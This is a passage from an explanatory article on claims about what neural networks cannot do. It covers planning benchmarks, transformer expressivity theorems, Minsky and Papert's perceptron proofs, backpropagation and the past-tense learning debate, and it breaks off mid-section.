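# Claimed hard limits of deep learning and how they fared

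## What is a claimed limit, and when has it been overcome?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, from image recognition to chatbots. Since the 1950s, researchers and critics have said that neural networks, or computers of any kind, would not be able to do things such as translate well, recognise everyday objects, use common sense or pass for a human in conversation. Many of these statements name a task clearly enough to be checked later. A *claimed limit* is a statement of this kind, with an author and a date, that some class of systems cannot do a named task or will not do it for a long time.

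Alan Turing (1950) discussed objections about machines that took the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X could be telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly or enjoying strawberries and cream. People usually offered no support for these statements, and Turing suspected that they rested on unconscious induction. A person has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing attributed much of the narrowness to the very small memories of most machines. His explanation is a reason to ask whether a claimed limit applies to a whole class of systems or only to those its author had seen, though it doesn't refute any particular claim.

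### Networks, training and benchmarks

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends out a number that depends on the sum. Take a single unit for spotting junk mail, with two inputs. One input is 1 if the message contains the word "prize" and 0 if it doesn't. The other is 1 if the recipient knows the sender and 0 if not. Let the weights be 2 and −3, and let the unit output 1, meaning junk, whenever the sum is above 1. A prize from a stranger gives

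2 × 1 + (−3) × 0 = 2,

so the unit outputs 1. A prize from a friend gives 2 × 1 + (−3) × 1 = −1, and the unit outputs 0.

A training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the network on examples and, when the output is wrong, shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. If many of the strangers' prizes turn out to be genuine, the weight of 2 shrinks. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of units, where each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an image network whose early layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers learn to detect faces, though no programmer specified either.

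A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and often trained further to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one kind of task, such as reading X-rays. Some models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones) to work through long chains of thought.

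Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right number, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers need separate evidence that the score reflects the phenomenon, but only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any.

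### Four kinds of claim

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sorted predictions about AI by their content and grouped impossibility claims with other general statements about the field. Here it is more useful to sort the claims by their support, which can be a theorem, a report that current systems fail, an argument about what the task requires, or just a forecast. The short history of claims about whether language models can plan includes examples of most of these. In this literature, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The standard toy problem is Blocksworld, where the planner has to restack blocks in a given order and may only pick up a block with nothing on top of it.

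A theorem proves that no network in an exactly defined class can compute a particular function. The best-known early example is that no single unit like the junk-mail filter can compute XOR ("one or the other but not both"). Newer theorems concern the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long input gets no more rounds of computation than a short one. If a transformer must answer without first writing out intermediate steps, and stores its numbers with realistic precision, it can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority". Many problems that seem to need one step after another probably lie outside this class.

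All of this changes if the model may write intermediate steps, because each step goes back in as input to another pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the number of steps matters. If it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows as a polynomial of the length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The theorem about immediate answers is as true as it ever was; developers just stopped confining themselves to the systems it covers. (Nor has anyone proved that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, so the "cannot" often depends on a conjecture that most theorists believe.)

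People also read theorems too broadly. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a proof by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. The proof doesn't rule out a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever encounter, so it limits AI less than it might seem to.

Failure reports, by contrast, are observations of particular systems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave Blocksworld problems to BLOOM and two versions of GPT-3. Only about 3% of the resulting plans could be carried out and reached the goal, and human volunteers did far better. This is solid evidence about those three models, but Valmeekam and colleagues took it to confirm that "LLMs can't plan in autonomous mode", a claim about all large language models, including those not yet built.

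Later models did better. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6% of a set of Blocksworld problems. OpenAI's first reasoning models were "surprisingly effective", though their performance fell quickly as the plans got longer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models, used 360 new problems in eight domains. Some of its Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, while those in a commonly used older benchmark had at most five. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, with half an hour per problem on modest hardware, solved 234. The test sets differ too much to compare results across the two papers directly, but the models have clearly improved.

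Researchers tend to keep citing reports of a system's failures after better systems have replaced it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) traces citations of a 2017 paper which showed that automatically altered passages could fool reading-comprehension systems. The best system of 2017 scored 39 on one set of these passages, and by 2019 a newer one scored 69, yet authors kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference and found that none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone reading such a literature will therefore be comparing the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

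An argument that something is missing goes further than a failure report because it gives a reason for later systems to fail too. The missing thing may be rules, knowledge of the world, or understanding. In the dispute over planning, it was time to think. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a system that takes constant time to produce each word "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They set chains of thought aside in a footnote, on the ground that these change the nature of the prompt. The theorems had left the same possibility open. When Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, it sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) on one problem. The premise about constant time per word was roughly right, but it didn't follow that the total amount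 of work was fixed. A defender could reply that reasoning models are a new kind of system that the claim never covered. Whether that reply works depends on how one reads "LLM" in a paper from 2024.

Other arguments don't name a task. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model which sees only the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman accepts this if meaning is the relation between words and a world outside language, but points out that it doesn't imply anything about how well a model does on tasks that consist entirely of text. Several later papers cited the argument as if it did. Because the original claim doesn't predict which tests a model will fail, no test score can refute it.

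The remaining kind of claim is the forecast. A forecast with a date is the easiest claim to mark right or wrong. A forecast that something will never happen can be refuted but not confirmed. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of an airliner for ten passengers, "There will never be a bigger plane built." Forecasts also rely heavily on the forecaster's standing, which seems to be weak evidence of accuracy in this field. The predictions of when AI would arrive that Armstrong and colleagues had collected varied widely, and the experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's.

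### Doing the task and having the ability

People chose Blocksworld as a test because they thought that solving it would take a general ability to plan. So a result has to be judged in two ways. The *task is met* if a system did the named task to the standard set in the claim. The *ability is shown* if there is evidence that the system also has the broader ability the task was meant to test.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, draw on an old distinction from cognitive science between performance and competence. A student can cheat and perform well without being competent, or panic and perform badly despite being competent. Competence depends on how far a method carries over to new cases. In their example for machines, a program that looks up every sum in a giant table of memorised answers isn't competent at addition, because it can't answer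 a sum outside the table. A network that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no human adds that way.

The best evidence therefore comes from changing the cases. New problems guard against contamination, the presence of test items in the training data. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in their problems with a random string, so that a model could not rely on the meanings of words like "truck" or "drive". GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved problems to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231. Gemini's chains of thought showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains anyway, which could have helped it. But across the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems. Such a small drop is hard to explain by recall and is fairly good evidence of some general ability.

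It is less certain whether the ability is "planning". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that an ability, unlike height, is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, and the word for it may cover more than one thing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of small open models to 1,040 planning questions and found that two separate abilities explained the pattern better than one. With larger models and longer reasoning, the models got better at working out what a single action does, but hardly better at working out which states are reachable at all. None of the models had more than 27 billion weights, so this is itself a failure report on particular systems, but it is a reason not to infer one broad ability from one score.

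A model's failure can also be misleading. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at following deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

### An invented example

Five questions settle a case: who claimed what and when, which systems the claim covered, what standard it set, whether the task was met, and whether the ability was shown. Suppose that in June 2014 the crossword editor of a newspaper writes that no neural network will ever solve a cryptic crossword, because cryptic clues are little jokes and a machine has no sense of humour. (The editor and everything that follows are made up.)

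The claim has a clear author and date. The editor argues from what the task needs that neural networks will never do it. This isn't a failure report, since the editor tested nothing. The claim covers all neural networks, including future ones, so a language model from 2025 counts and a hand-written program that searches a dictionary doesn't. The standard for success is less clear, because "solve a cryptic crossword" could mean completing one grid by luck or completing grids reliably. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, without weakening or exaggerating it. A fair reading would require the network to complete the newspaper's daily grid about as often as an experienced solver does.

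Suppose that in 2022 a model gets a sixth of the clues right, and that in June 2025 another completes 90 out of 100 unpublished grids, compared with 85 for experienced solvers. Only the 2025 result meets the task, so the *lag*, the time from the claim to the date the task was met, is eleven years.

Whether the model has a sense of humour is still an open question, because a solver who knows the conventions of cryptic clues may not need to find anything funny. Suppose somebody asks the model to rate a few hundred new jokes, and its ratings agree with people's no better than chance. The model has then done the task without showing the ability. The editor was wrong that crosswords require a sense of humour, but may still be right that the machine lacks one. Close agreement would have been some evidence of the ability, though a critic could fairly ask for more than one test. If the editor now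 writes that filling in grids was never the point, and that the real test is to compose a good clue, that is a new claim, made in 2025.

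## What did Minsky and Papert prove that neural networks cannot do?

The first well-known impossibility theorems about neural networks concern the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructed its history from documents and interviews with people who had worked on it or funded it. The first machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed, mostly random wiring connected the sensors to the association units. Each response unit took a weighted sum of the association units' outputs and fired if the sum reached a threshold. Training changed only these weights.

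The training rule raised the weights on a response unit's active inputs if the unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if it fired when it should not have. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights does the task, this rule will find one after finitely many corrections. The proof does not establish which tasks have such a setting.

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented a simulated perceptron in Washington. After seeing 30 to 40 squares, it had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field, and it got 97 of 100 trials right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported a prediction that future models would translate speech instantly. Rosenblatt afterwards compared the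 reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had written in 1959 that the machine was capable of original ideas. As Olazaran points out, the simulated perceptron classified images by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size if they had appeared at random positions.

### One unit and XOR

The simplest task with no good setting of the weights is XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let a unit have weights w₁ and w₂ and output 1 when its weighted sum is above a threshold θ. The four input cases then require:

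- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot find weights and a threshold that satisfy all four.

A hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In Olazaran's example, the hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only if both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

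| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers knew by the early 1960s that hidden units could do this. What they lacked was a good rule for training them.

### Order, parity and connectedness

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved theorems much stronger than the XOR result, which people often describe as the discovery that discredited the perceptron. Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, had been at school with Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences. Papert was a mathematician who had studied learning with Jean Piaget. Their *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) set out the core of the theory, and their *Perceptrons* (1969) developed it at length.

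Minsky and Papert allowed each association unit to be any yes-or-no test of the picture, including XOR of two points. The output is still a weighted vote of the tests. Without some restriction on the tests, this model could decide any property, because a single test could depend on the whole picture and give the answer. So they asked how many points each test needs to depend on. The *order* of a property is the smallest k such that a weighted vote of tests, each depending on at most k points, decides the property correctly for every picture.

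Some properties that sound hard have a low order. A figure isn't convex if it contains two points whose midpoint lies outside it. Each test needs only three points, so convexity has order at most 3 however large the picture is. The property of containing exactly M black points has order 2.

Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, is as bad as possible: over n points it has order n. To see why, suppose that a vote of tests on at most k points gets parity right, with a total above 0 for odd pictures and below 0 for even ones. (There are finitely many pictures, so a small shift of the threshold removes any exact ties.)

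The first step is to rewrite each test as a weighted sum of *masks*, which are tests that give 1 if all the points in some set are black. For instance, the test "exactly one of a and b is black" equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is the mask for the pair. A test on k points can always be written using masks of at most k points.

The next step uses symmetry. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are black, so the vote still works after any shuffle. The average of all these shuffled votes also works, because averaging totals of the same sign keeps that sign. In the averaged vote, all masks of the same size have the same weight.

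The total now depends only on m, the number of black points. A picture with m black points satisfies m masks of size 1, m(m − 1)/2 masks of size 2, and so on, which makes the total

P(m) = β₀ + β₁m + β₂m(m − 1)/2 + …,

a polynomial of degree at most k. But P has to be negative at 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n. It crosses zero n times, and a polynomial of degree k has at most k roots, so k is at least n. With two points this is XOR again, and P(m) = 2m − m² − ½ does the job, with the values −½, ½ and −½.

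To compute parity on a retina of 400 points, at least one test would have to look at all 400, but an association unit in the Mark 1 could receive at most 40 connections. Even with large enough tests, the weights would grow exponentially. The natural formula for parity gives masks of one, two, three and four points the weights 1, −2, 4 and −8, and Minsky and Papert proved that growth of this kind is unavoidable.

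Connectedness, whether all the black squares of a picture form one piece, has no fixed order either. Take a picture of 2m + 1 rows, each 4m² squares wide, and colour the first, third, fifth and every other odd row black. The figure is connected exactly when each of the m rows in between contains at least one black square as a bridge. Averaging over shuffles within each bridge row turns the vote into a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of black squares in those rows. Now set

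xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² for t = 0, 1, 2, …, 2m.

If t is odd, exactly one bridge row is empty and the figure is disconnected. If t is even, every row has a bridge and the figure is connected. The total therefore changes sign 2m times as t grows. Since the total is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k, k must be at least m, and m can be as large as we like. For a picture of 100 by 100 squares whose edges wrap around, Minsky and Papert found that some tests must each use many hundreds of points.

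These limits don't apply to computers in general. Minsky and Papert showed that an ordinary serial program can check connectedness with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the picture's size. Rosenblatt's side didn't think the two tasks were a fair test of perception. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, pointed out in a 1970 review that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and can't tell at a glance which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected.

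### The judgment about more layers

The theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and a limit on how much of the input each test can use. The book offered little more than an opinion about machines with more trainable layers. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that somebody might find a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls this judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh, since Minsky and Papert invited others to check it, but they were still claiming a limit without a theorem to support it.

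Their 1967 paper already contained evidence against it. The paper discussed Gamba machines, in which every test is a weighted-sum unit that may look at the whole picture. Such a machine solves parity for a picture of n points with n hidden units. The first fires if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output unit gives them the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 in turn. With three black points the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. So parity, which has the highest possible order, needs only n units and tiny weights once there is a hidden layer. They thought connectedness would still take an exponential number of units. The parity construction is hard to reconcile with what Minsky and Papert (1971) wrote in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. They said that almost nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute, and that they believed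 it was little more than a low-order perceptron could.

### Did the book end the funding?

Research on neural networks shrank in the late 1960s and stayed small for more than a decade. In the popular version of events, Minsky and Papert's book was the cause. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, when he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons "but our book put a stop to those". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as Snow White, with neural networks as the princess and Minsky and himself as the huntsman sent to kill her. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work, and that they did it partly to stop money going to applications they considered misleading. But he said that readers had taken the book to prove much more than it did, and that more than half of it was positive findings about perceptrons.

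The dates in Olazaran's account don't fit the popular version well. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing by the mid-1960s. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to building a robot. Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out. The Office made grants of about $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA had the large sums, but it backed the rival approach of programming computers with symbols and rules. From about 1965 the military agencies also wanted clearer practical returns. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

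So the book can't have started the decline, though its arguments may have contributed before publication, since many of them were well known by the mid-1960s. It probably did more to prolong the decline, because people took theorems about one layer to apply to all neural networks. Block had objected to this in his review, writing that Rosenblatt's group regarded the simple perceptron as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure. In the *Foreword* to a reissue of the book, Bottou (2017) considers the whole dispute "the wrong question" and is more interested in what Minsky and Papert thought the research was missing.

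### Training the hidden layers

In the 1960s, multilayer networks lacked a way to determine how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. When the output is wrong, the perceptron rule adjusts the weights that lead directly into the output unit, but it has no target output for the hidden units. Sharp thresholds make the problem worse because a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

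Backpropagation solves both problems. Paul Werbos described the method in a 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. The method replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight has a small effect on the output. It then works backwards from the error, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed.

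Suppose the output is 0.7 and should be 0. For the usual curve, the slope at an output of o is o(1 − o), so the output unit's error signal is (0 − 0.7) × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.147. A hidden unit with output 0.6 feeds the output unit through a weight of −2. Its own error signal is

−2 × (−0.147) × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.071.

The signal is positive, so this hidden unit should have been more active, because it pushes the output down and the output was too high. Each weight now changes by its unit's error signal times the input on that connection times a small step size. With more layers, the same calculation continues backwards.

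One of the first demonstrations was a network that learned XOR after 2,232 presentations, or 558 passes through the four cases. Papert asked whether one should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that Minsky and Papert had been too pessimistic about multilayer machines.

The theorems still held. They are about whether suitable weights exist, and no training method can find weights that don't. A later online comment under Minsky's name correctly makes this point. The "sterile" judgment proved wrong, and refuting it took 17 years if a working method for small networks is enough. Nobody found the powerful convergence theorem. Backpropagation can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, but it turned out to be useful anyway.

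Minsky and Papert weren't persuaded. In the 1988 expanded edition, they wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected this kind of training to fail on large problems because of such dead ends, enormous weights and slow learning. This forecast was wrong too, since today's language models are very large networks trained with backpropagation.

### Parity again, with transformers

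Parity was later used again as a test case, this time for the transformer. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, and each position collects information from the others by *attention*. It scores every position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. Michael Hahn proved two limits on self-attention in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020).

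One result covers transformers with *hard* attention, where each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. With a fixed number of layers and heads, such a transformer can't compute parity at every input length. Hahn showed that fixing some of the input bits can make the heads attend to those bits and leave some of the others unread, even though every unread bit affects the answer.

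Hahn's result is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention that spreads over many positions. If the network's weights stay the same as the input grows, and every component responds smoothly to small changes, then flipping one of n bits moves the output by at most a constant divided by n. Since flipping a bit also switches the correct answer between "odd" and "even", the network's probabilities for the two both approach one half as the input grows, though the correct answer may still get the higher probability every time.

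David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this gap in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) to write down weights for a two-layer transformer that gets parity right at every length. The first layer averages the n bits, which gives k/n if k of them are 1. The network then marks position k, and the second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. The final signal shrinks like 1/n, as Hahn's bound requires, but its sign is always right. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales signals and violates Hahn's smoothness assumption, makes the output as confident as one likes.

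Training may not find such weights even though they exist. Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that when the answer depends on every bit of the input, the weights that work are isolated points in the space of possible weights, and changing them slightly makes them fail. This resembles Minsky and Papert's complaint that Rosenblatt's learning theorem ignored the size of the weights and the time needed to find them.

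Chain of thought makes parity much easier. The model can write down a running answer after each bit, so each step only requires XOR of the previous answer and the next bit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of digits for every stored number. Without intermediate steps, such a transformer can't compute parity, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. With T steps, and internal vectors that grow with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

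In 2025, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer learns a version of parity quickly if the training also rewards correct intermediate answers. Learning from final answers alone takes very many updates. The same year, Alireza Amiri and colleagues showed in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, for transformers with hard attention, the number of chain-of-thought steps needed to compute parity must grow roughly in proportion to the input's length.

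Connectedness has also returned, as the question of whether a path links two points of a network. Transformers of fixed depth probably can't answer this for inputs of every size, though the proof relies on a widely believed conjecture. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can answer it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's size.

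The comment under Minsky's name includes a guess, admittedly without a "decent proof", that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the picture has points. The guess is wrong. One layer can record which pairs of black points are adjacent. Two more layers can find all pairs linked by a path of at most two steps, by checking every possible point in the middle, and each further pair of layers doubles the path length the network can detect. A picture of 10,000 points needs 14 doublings, or about 30 layers. Each doubling takes about a trillion units, so nobody would build it this way, but that number grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

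## Could a neural network learn the past tense without being given rules?

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland brought neural networks into a dispute about language with *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that did much to revive neural networks. They trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense, a task they chose because linguists often cited it as evidence that children learn rules. Jean Berko had found in 1958 that children who hear a made-up verb such as "rick" tend to say "ricked", which they can't have memorised. Many children also start saying "comed" after a period of correctly saying "came". The usual explanation was that they had learned the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a system could behave this way without containing the rule.

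### How the 1986 network worked

The network had to represent words of different lengths with a fixed set of units. Rumelhart and McClelland did this by cutting each word into overlapping triples of sounds. If # marks the edge of a word and A is the vowel in "came", that word becomes #kA, kAm and Am#. English has too many possible triples for a computer of 1986 to give each one a unit, so each unit stood for a rough description of a triple, such as "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant". That unit came on for both kAm and the middle triple of "bid". Each triple switched on 16 of the 460 input units, plus some similar ones to help the network generalise. Another 460 units represented the past tense in the same way. Every input unit connected to every output unit, with no hidden layer, and training used Rosenblatt's perceptron rule.

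Take the verb "come". Its vowel is short and the vowel in "came" is long, so the output unit for "interrupted consonant, long vowel, interrupted consonant" has to learn to fire when "come" goes in. Units in this network fire at random, with a probability that depends on how far the weighted sum exceeds the threshold. At first the weights are 0. If the threshold is 0 too, the unit fires half the time. Suppose that "come" switches on 100 input units (an invented number) and the output unit wrongly stays off. The rule raises those 100 weights by 1 each and lowers the threshold by 1. The next time, the sum will be 101 above the threshold, and the unit will fire with probability

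1 / (1 + e^(−101/200)) ≈ 0.62.

The network's output is a set of active features. To read it as a word, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied likely candidates, here "came", "come", "comed" and "camed". A second program then scored each candidate by how many of the active features it accounted for.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it soon did well on them. After ten passes, they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. Most corrections now trained the network to keep the vowel and add a "t" or "d" sound. For about 20 passes, forms like "comed" scored higher than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then scored higher again, and after 200 passes the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

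Rumelhart and McClelland also tested 86 verbs that the network had never seen. This time the program had to build its own answers, which was so slow that doing it throughout training would have taken more than three years of computing. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, only the correct form scored above the cut-off. The network also produced "wept" and "clung" as possible answers for "weep" and "cling". But it produced "membled" for "mail" and "squawked" for "squat", and no answer reached the cut-off for six verbs, including "jump".

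### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), called the model a "tour de force" for being so explicit, but criticized it. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, report that Pinker and Prince estimated that it preferred the right past tense for only about 67% of verbs. (The estimate matches the 48 out of 72 unseen regular verbs, which is probably where it comes from.) The model also blended regular and irregular forms, as in "ated", and sometimes treated regular verbs as irregular, giving "pang" for "ping", a kind of error children seldom make. Children do sometimes say things like "ated", but Pinker and Prince thought blending was the wrong explanation. In Pinker's view, such children have mistaken "ate" for the present tense.

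The network represented some different words identically. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words consist of the triples #al, alg, lga, gal and al#. The longer word repeats some of them, but the network could not record how many times a triple occurred. Conversely, "slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, though they differ only in the order of two neighbouring sounds.

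Pinker and Prince also objected to the training schedule. The network went through a stage of producing forms like "comed" because its training set gained many regular verbs on the eleventh pass, but surveys of speech to children had found that the proportion of regular verbs stays about the same over time.

These are faults of one model, and a better way of encoding words or a steadier mix of verbs in training might fix them. Pinker and Prince also made a broader argument. They were willing to accept networks as the hardware on which the mind runs its rules, but not as a replacement for rules, and they concluded that the facts about language and its development "provide good evidence for such rules". In their own theory, a rule produces regular forms and memory supplies irregular ones. The rule applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, so a speaker can say that one politician "out-Gorbacheved"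 another. A network that only associates sounds with sounds should have trouble when a new verb resembles none of the old ones. It could also learn patterns that no human language has, such as forming the past tense by saying the verb backwards, so that "brag" becomes "garb". Both objections would apply to many networks besides Rumelhart and McClelland's.

### Systematicity and infants

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. We would expect this if the mind builds thoughts out of parts according to a grammar, since both sentences combine the same parts in the same way. But a network could learn to handle one sentence and not the other, so if it does handle both, its design doesn't explain why. If somebody designs a network that is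 bound to handle both, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it simply implements a symbol system and so doesn't threaten their theory.

This assumes that systematicity has to come from the design of the mind rather than from experience. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Networks that had seen "jump" only by itself got only about 1% of the commands that combined it with other words right. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages that each used the words differently. It then interpreted new combinations about as well as people did, so an ordinary network can learn to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the training was chosen to reward systematicity, and that the theory needs to explain why minds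 are systematic at all. But the people in the experiment weren't perfectly systematic either, which makes it less obvious that the design of the mind guarantees systematicity.

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants could learn rules. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences that followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infants then heard sentences of both patterns made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each sentence played from beside a flashing light, and the experimenters measured how long the infant looked towards the light. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the sentence had the unfamiliar pattern. Two further experiments made it unlikely that the infants were relying on the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants, or just noticing a doubled syllable.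 Marcus concluded that the infants had learned a relation between variables, such as "the third syllable is the same as the first".

A standard network of the time, trained to predict the next syllable, fails this test if each syllable has its own output unit. The unit for "wo" never had to fire during training, so training only adjusted its weights to keep it off. Anything the network learned about "ga" is stored in other weights.

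Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a network they had first trained to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before. It then distinguished the two patterns in new syllables. Marcus answered that their training had supplied the rule, because something had to work out "same" or "different" in order to correct the network. James McClelland and David Plaut pointed out that a network could generalise if its codes for the old and new syllables overlapped. Infants have heard months of speech before the experiment, so the replies seem enough to show that Marcus's result doesn't imply built-in rules, though they don't establish how infants distinguish the patterns.

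### A network that learned the past tense

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the original task with an encoder-decoder network, a design developed for machine translation. One recurrent network reads the verb sound by sound, and another writes the past tense sound by sound while looking back at the input. The model therefore keeps the sounds in order, can distinguish *algal* from *algalgal*, and needs no list of candidates. It received no rules and no information about which sounds are alike.

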